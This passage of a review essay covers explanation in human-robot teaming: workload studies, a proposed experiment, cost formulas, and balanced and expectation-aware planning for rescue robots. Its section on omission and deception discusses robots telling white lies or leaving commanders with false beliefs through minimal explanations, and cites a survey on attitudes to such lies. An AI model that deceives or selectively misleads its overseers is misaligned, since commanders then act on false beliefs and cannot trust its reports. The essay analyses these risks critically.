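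Pictures may help people understand a correction without making them better at using it. Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021), in *VizXP*, gave people a delivery-planning problem containing one error and asked them to write a plan. They then explained the error, using either text or highlighted diagrams. They recruited 200 people but analysed only 169, mainly because 30 couldn't produce a valid first plan.

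| Measure | Diagrams | Text | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions right, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| People who corrected their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
| Average time to correct it | 203 s | 251 s | 0.48 |

Even with diagrams and no competing task, three in ten people failed to fix their plan after a single correction. Some of these failures were probably slips, since 11 people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly and still submitted a wrong plan. But even slips contradict the completeness proof's assumption that a person who receives a correction will plan correctly with it.

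*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) measured workload, which Kumar and colleagues did not. Its 213 participants worked with a program that suggests which settings to try next. Overall NASA-TLX workload was almost the same for all three explanation formats (*p* = 0.89). People reported lower mental demand with an explanation than without one, whatever its format.

### A test of length under pressure

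None of these experiments tested how a busy person handles the full set of differences. A direct test of the objection could reuse the rescue maps, with more differences and a commander who has other work to do.

Participants would first study the old blueprint and pass a quiz on it, so that the researchers know what they believe. Each new map would then differ from the blueprint in 20 ways, two of which explain the robot's route. The participant would receive one of four messages:

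- no explanation
- the two corrections that explain the route
- all 20 corrections in random order
- all 20, with the important two marked at the top

The two long messages contain the same information, so any difference in people's results comes from having to find the important corrections. Comparing the marked list with the two-item message shows how much the other 18 corrections hinder readers. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) similarly separates length from type by comparing two types of explanation, first at equal sizes and then at different ones.

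Half the maps would have a 45-second deadline. If people need about four seconds for each correction, that is ample for two corrections and too short for 20. On half the maps with a deadline and half of those without, participants would also listen to a radio channel and report which crews were low on air. Four messages, two time conditions and two radio conditions make 16 combinations, and each person could do one map in each. The researchers would rotate the maps between combinations so that an easy map didn't favour one message.

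The participant would make two decisions on each map: whether to approve the robot's route, and where to send a second team. The second decision should depend on some of the 18 corrections that have nothing to do with the robot's route, because the full list might be useful enough there to justify its length. On a quarter of the maps, the robot should propose a second-best route, along with two true corrections that make it look like the best. Only someone with the full list could discover the better route. This would stop people from scoring well by trusting the robot every time, and it would show how often people miss a planner's mistake when they get a short message.

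Load would need two measures. Participants could complete the NASA-TLX after every map, as *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) had people do after every trial. People in that study who acted on a robot's requests finished six trials in a median of 11.3 minutes, so the questionnaire needn't take long. The second measure would be how much worse people did on the radio task than when it was their only task. Ruan and colleagues used a baseline of this kind for their 3D-object task.

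To measure situation awareness, the researchers would freeze some maps and ask SAGAT questions. They would separately score answers about the robot's route, the rest of the building and the crews on the radio. They should write the questions before seeing any results, and keep slow or confused participants in the analysis.

If Chakraborti and colleagues are right about overload, the unmarked list should lead to worse decisions or lower awareness than the two corrections, and the gap should widen when participants have the deadline and the radio to deal with. A higher NASA-TLX score with equally good decisions would mean the long message was tiring but harmless, at least over a single session. If the marked list did as well as the two corrections, the problem would be finding the important items, and the robot could send everything as long as it had worked out which items to mark.

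The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison within each person, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, it is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. An effect of 0.3 requires about 90 people. Testing whether the deadline widens the gap would probably take more, because that estimate combines four noisy scores from each person instead of two. The researchers should also decide beforehand how large a loss they would tolerate, say five percentage points in correct decisions. Otherwise a small study that found no significant difference could pass for proof that long messages are safe.

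A follow-up study could give everyone the same 20 corrections and vary the delivery: all at once, each when it becomes relevant, or each when it becomes relevant with the full map always in view. Students could take part in the first round, but the study should be repeated with fire commanders, who are used to reading floor plans under pressure.

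## Choosing between the full difference, a shorter message and a different plan

Until someone tests long messages on busy people, a designer has to decide what the robot should send from rough estimates. One way is to convert every cost into seconds of delay and add them up:

cost = *S* + *T* + *R* + *eR* + *H* + *P*.

*S* is the time the robot spends searching for a message, *T* is the time the message takes to send, and *R* is the time the commander spends reading it. The weight *e* is how many seconds of delay the team would accept to save the commander one second of attention. *H* is the expected harm from facts the message leaves out, and *P* is how much longer the plan takes than the robot's best plan.

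To estimate *H*, the robot takes each missing fact and multiplies the chance that the commander will make a mistake without it by the time that mistake would waste. If there is a 5% chance that the commander will send a crew into a blocked corridor and lose ten minutes, leaving out the rubble wastes 30 seconds on average, while reading about it might take five seconds. The robot should handle facts separately when a mistake about them could kill someone, because converting that harm into seconds makes little sense.

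A robot could then decide in this order:

1. It sends any fact that affects someone's safety immediately, even if the fact has nothing to do with its plan.
2. It checks whether its plan already looks best in the commander's model. If so, it has nothing to explain.
3. It works out the cost of sending the full difference, which requires no search.
4. It estimates the cost of a shorter message, including the search and the harm from what the message omits.
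5. It estimates the cost of a different plan that needs less explaining.
6. It picks the cheapest option, says how many corrections it has left out, and provides them on request.

Nobody has measured *e* or *H* for a rescue commander. The length of a search is also unknown until the search finishes, so the robot would have to estimate it from earlier searches.

### Reading time against search time

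Suppose the commander needs five seconds to read each correction and find it on the map. Sending time is too short to matter here. The table shows how long the commander would take at that speed for the first problem in each domain that Chakraborti and colleagues tested in 2017. The shorter message is the MCE, the shortest complete explanation.

| Problem | Reading the full difference | Reading the MCE | Searching for the MCE | Total for the MCE |
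|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld 1 | 50 s (10 corrections) | 10 s (2 corrections) | 18.9 s | 28.9 s |
| Rover 1 | 50 s (10 corrections) | 10 s (2 corrections) | 100.9 s | 110.9 s |
| Logistics 1 | 25 s (5 corrections) | 20 s (4 corrections) | 73.5 s | 93.5 s |

The commander would understand the plan sooner with the MCE in BlocksWorld 1, but sooner with the full difference in the other two. The MCE is quicker in only three of all 12 problems. If the commander reads each correction in less than about 2.4 seconds, the full difference is quicker in BlocksWorld 1 too.

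The message that arrives sooner can take more effort to read. In Rover 1, the MCE arrives later but takes 40 seconds less to read. The commander can answer the radio while the robot searches, but not while reading a list. The MCE is the better choice in Rover 1 if *e* is above about 1.5, meaning that a second of the commander's attention is worth at least a second and a half of delay. In Logistics 1, *e* would have to be almost 14, because a search of more than a minute removes only one correction.

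Faster computation would change many of these results. If the searches ran three times as fast, the MCE would be quicker in seven of the 12 problems, and at 15 times the speed it would be quicker in ten. In the last two, both Logistics problems, the MCE contains every difference, so searching can never save time. Newer methods have already cut some searches from minutes to less than a second. The choice of search also matters. In Logistics 1, the backward search for an MME, which stays complete after any later correction, took 13.7 seconds and also returned four corrections. This brought the total down from 93.5 seconds to 33.7, which is still longer than the full difference would take.

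A robot can also start the search as soon as it has a plan, before anyone asks. If the search is finished when the question comes, the only delay is the reading time, which is 10 seconds instead of 50 in BlocksWorld 1. This works well for a robot that is already driving and less well for one waiting at the entrance for approval. If the robot then discovers new rubble but keeps the same plan, it can run the planner once to check whether the old message still works, instead of repeating the search.

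The robot could also send the full list immediately and highlight the important items when the search ends. In BlocksWorld 1, the highlights would appear after 19 seconds, and the commander would need at most about ten more. In Rover 1, the commander would have finished the list long before the search ended. The delay is therefore about as short as with the better of the two messages. But this can mean more work for the commander, who may spend 19 seconds reading items that turn out not to matter. If the commander has other work to do, it would be better to hold the list back.

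### The case for sending everything

Searching for a shorter message gains little when there are only a few differences. Fetch's three corrections take 15 seconds to read at the same speed, and the MCE saves ten seconds. The people who sent every difference on the small rescue maps may have made the same judgement. However, a short list at the start of a mission can grow long if the building keeps changing and the robot sends nothing for an hour.

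A briefing before the mission is a good time for a long list, because the commander has attention to spare. Thirty corrections would take two and a half minutes, and later messages would only need to cover what had changed since. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* cites earlier findings that efficient teams need less explicit communication, and suggests that model reconciliation can account for this. But a briefing can't include rubble that the robot hasn't found yet, so it is more useful for lasting facts about the robot, such as Fetch's need to tuck in its arm. People also forget, and a robot that assumes the commander remembers everything may later leave out a correction the commander needs.

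The full difference also suits a robot that will have many plans to explain. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that MCEs for different plans can conflict, because the correction that explains a second plan may make the first look wrong. Sending everything at once prevents this. It doesn't reduce total reading, because a series of short messages that never repeats a correction can't contain more items than the full list. In BlocksWorld 1, five messages of two corrections each would take the same 50 seconds to read, but they would interrupt the commander five times and might each require a separate search.

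Later corrections can't undermine an MME, and the one for BlocksWorld 1 has only three items. Finding it took more than 18 minutes, so the robot would have to search in advance. An MME also covers only one plan, so the next plan may need another message.

After an accident, investigators will want to know what information the robot had and what it sent the commander. A full record would help them, but the commander doesn't have to read it during the mission. The robot can save both models and a timestamped copy of every message, then upload the file when the radio is idle. The log should also record which messages the commander opened, since sending a warning doesn't prove that anyone saw it.

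The best reason to send everything is that a fact irrelevant to the robot's plan may be vital to another decision, such as the location of rubble that a second team could walk into. If the robot knows where the crews are going, it can cover this case with a separate safety alert. Otherwise, it can't tell which facts matter for their safety, and it should lean towards sending more.

Giving details only on request protects the commander less. Besch and colleagues, whose wheelchair-mounted arm explains itself when the user asks, note that people may not realise that the robot has no information about an object or an action. Similarly, a commander who believes a corridor is clear has no reason to ask about it. The robot therefore needs to alert the commander to dangerous surprises, but it can wait for a request before explaining other facts the commander might be curious about.

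The commander should also be able to reply to the corrections. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a program that helps a commander plan the response to several fires. In one example, RADAR reports that the commander must alert the fire chief before sending either rescuers or large engines. The commander accepts the rule for rescuers but rejects the one for engines, and RADAR changes its plan accordingly.

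### Omission and deception

A short message can work because the person is still wrong about something else. For example, the tucked-arm rule alone explains Fetch's plan to someone who doesn't know that Fetch must also crouch. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that minimal explanations could be called "lies by omission" for this reason, but they use "lie" only for statements the robot knows to be false.

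The researchers defend leaving out some differences on the grounds that people do the same. In a footnote to the 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues call it "a very useful property" that an explanation can omit other differences, and they compare this to doctors telling patients less than they tell colleagues. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* raises the same worry about robots that ask questions first, but adds that people also select which causes to mention and that similar behaviour in machines deserves study.

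The comparison with doctors doesn't settle the matter, since Sreedharan and colleagues cite a long debate about what doctors may withhold. A patient who hears a simplified diagnosis also usually knows that there is more to learn, whereas a commander who receives two corrections might assume that the rest of the map is accurate. The robot could prevent this by adding a line such as "8 other differences, none affecting this route". An MME goes further, because its conclusion still holds if the person learns about the other differences.

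Sometimes a false statement would be shorter than any true explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot free to contradict its own model could deceive people this way, and that giving it this ability may raise significant ethical concerns. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

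In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people what they thought of such lies. Participants imagined a search of a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, a searcher takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. A truthful explanation has to mention every blockage, but the searcher could falsely say that a single door is blocked. The scenario gives limited bandwidth as a reason for the lie.

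One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and a third imagined misleading a robot. People were divided on misleading a teammate, though they were more receptive to white lies in explanations than to some other kinds of deception. When the question added that the teammate would probably find out, support for these white lies disappeared in both groups where the teammate was human and remained only in the group where the teammate was a robot.

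A true summary was much more popular. The searcher could say that the left and right sides of the building have no connection in the upper part of the map. This is accurate and as short as the lie, although the searcher didn't use it when planning. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected, and support was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation. A robot with a long list should therefore look for a true summary before leaving facts out.

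The survey is limited as evidence because people were told in the questions that the false statement would work better, which a real robot couldn't be sure of. None of the questions covered saying too little, either. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a robot's information may be wrong, and that people may judge a robot that lied more harshly than one that made an honest mistake. They also note that lying can be harder to compute, because there are many more false changes to a model than true ones.

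### A costlier plan that needs less explaining

The robot can also reduce the explanation by changing what it does. An explicable plan is one that comes as close as possible to what the person expects. A balanced plan is a compromise: it costs more than the robot's best plan but needs fewer corrections. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti and colleagues choose a plan π and a set of corrections E together, so as to minimise

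|E| + α × (*C*(π, M_R) − *C*\*(M_R)).

Here |E| is the number of corrections, and the bracketed term is the plan's extra cost over the robot's best plan. The plan must work in the robot's model and be optimal in the human's model after the corrections. The weight α is the number of corrections the robot would send to avoid one unit of extra plan cost. When α is 0, the robot minimizes only the number of corrections. When α is at least the total number of differences and plan costs are whole numbers, the robot has no reason to give up its best plan.

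In a demonstration, a Fetch robot had to take a photograph in a damaged building. The commander expected it to use a path that was now blocked. With a low α, the robot cleared rubble from a different corridor, which was slow, and sent one correction about the blocked path. With a high α, it took a quicker route through two newly opened passages and sent three corrections.

They also report averages for the plans in their study of rescue maps. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for those averages.

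| Plan | Corrections | Plan cost | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's best | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 10.5α |

On these figures, the robot should follow its best plan if α is above 0.5, the balanced plan if α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the explicable plan if α is below that. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the averages for the three plans come from 124, 25 and 40 cases respectively, and not every map had all three kinds of plan.

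Reading time can help set α. At five seconds per correction, switching from the best plan to the balanced one saves 7.5 seconds of reading and adds three units of plan cost. If only delay matters, the switch is worthwhile when each unit takes less than 2.5 seconds. Switching again to the explicable plan saves another five seconds but adds 7.5 more units, so each unit would have to take less than 0.7 seconds. A robot crossing a damaged building will usually do better to explain its best plan, unless the commander's attention is much more valuable than the robot's time.

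People in the study asked for an explanation of the balanced plan about as often as they did for the robot's best plan, because both looked wasteful on the old map.

Omission is more worrying with a balanced plan than with an MCE. An MCE convinces the person that the robot's best plan is the best, which is true in the robot's model. With the balanced plan in the photograph example, the single correction convinces the commander that clearing the rubble is the best option, even though the robot knows of a quicker route. An explicable plan can leave even more false beliefs in place. If the robot admitted that it knew a better route, it would probably have to explain that route as well.

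When a robot has several equally good plans, it can choose the one that needs the shortest explanation. It misses this chance if it looks for an explanation only after settling on a plan. A robot whose software has just changed can also introduce its new abilities gradually, explaining a few of them while still doing some tasks the old way.

Finding the right combination can take a long time. With ten differences, the researchers' program took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes on each of six test problems. It needs to search only once per problem, whatever the value of α, so a robot could do much of the work in advance and choose α once it is clear how busy the commander is. The version the researchers built may return a longer explanation than necessary, as Sreedharan and colleagues note in their book, correcting the paper's claim that the program finds the smallest possible one.

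The formula counts corrections and plan cost from the robot's side. Chakraborti and colleagues say that it leaves out the cognitive burden on the person, and they recommend adding it. The book gives a broader formula with separate weights for the cost of the plan, the cost of communicating, and how puzzling the plan remains afterwards. Ideally, the communication cost would include how hard the message is for the person to understand, but the book gives no way to measure that.

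### Actions that reveal information

A robot can correct a belief without sending anything if the commander is watching. A commander who thinks a door is locked will learn that it isn't when the robot opens it. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner that takes this into account. It treats each correction as an action with its own cost and adds these actions to the ones that move the robot. For every fact, the planner tracks what is true and what the commander believes. The robot can take a step only if it is possible and the commander believes it is possible.

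In their example, a robot has to cross a building from point P1 to P17. The commander wrongly believes that the passage from P16 to P17 is clear, that the passage from P2 to P3 is blocked, and that a door at P8 is locked. An ordinary move and opening the door each cost 10, and going through the doorway costs 20.

When each correction costs 1, the planner chooses the robot's best route, which has eight moves and costs 80, and sends corrections about both passages, for a total of 82. When each correction costs 100, the planner chooses the route through the door. That route costs 100 (counting one move that the printed plan skips) but needs only the correction about P16 to P17, so the total is 200, compared with 280 for the best route and its two corrections.

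The researchers then replaced the requirement that the plan look optimal with a penalty for looking worse than optimal. The robot kept the route through the door and dropped the last correction. The commander might still wonder why it didn't go through P16, but the penalty for that was smaller than the penalty for sending the correction.

The method solved 39 of 75 test problems, while a version of the earlier search for balanced plans solved 22. In a domain about lifts, the method solved all 15 problems in an average of 59 seconds, and the earlier search solved one. But in a domain about satellites, the method solved only two.

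Revealing facts through actions doesn't help a commander who must approve the route before the robot sets off. The commander also has to be watching and to draw the right conclusion. Seeing the robot go through a door, for example, doesn't prove the door was unlocked, because the robot might have forced it. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the robot assume people make only simple inferences, rather than expect an observer to reason backwards through the entire plan. If the commander is outside, watching also requires a camera feed, which uses far more bandwidth than sending a few corrections.
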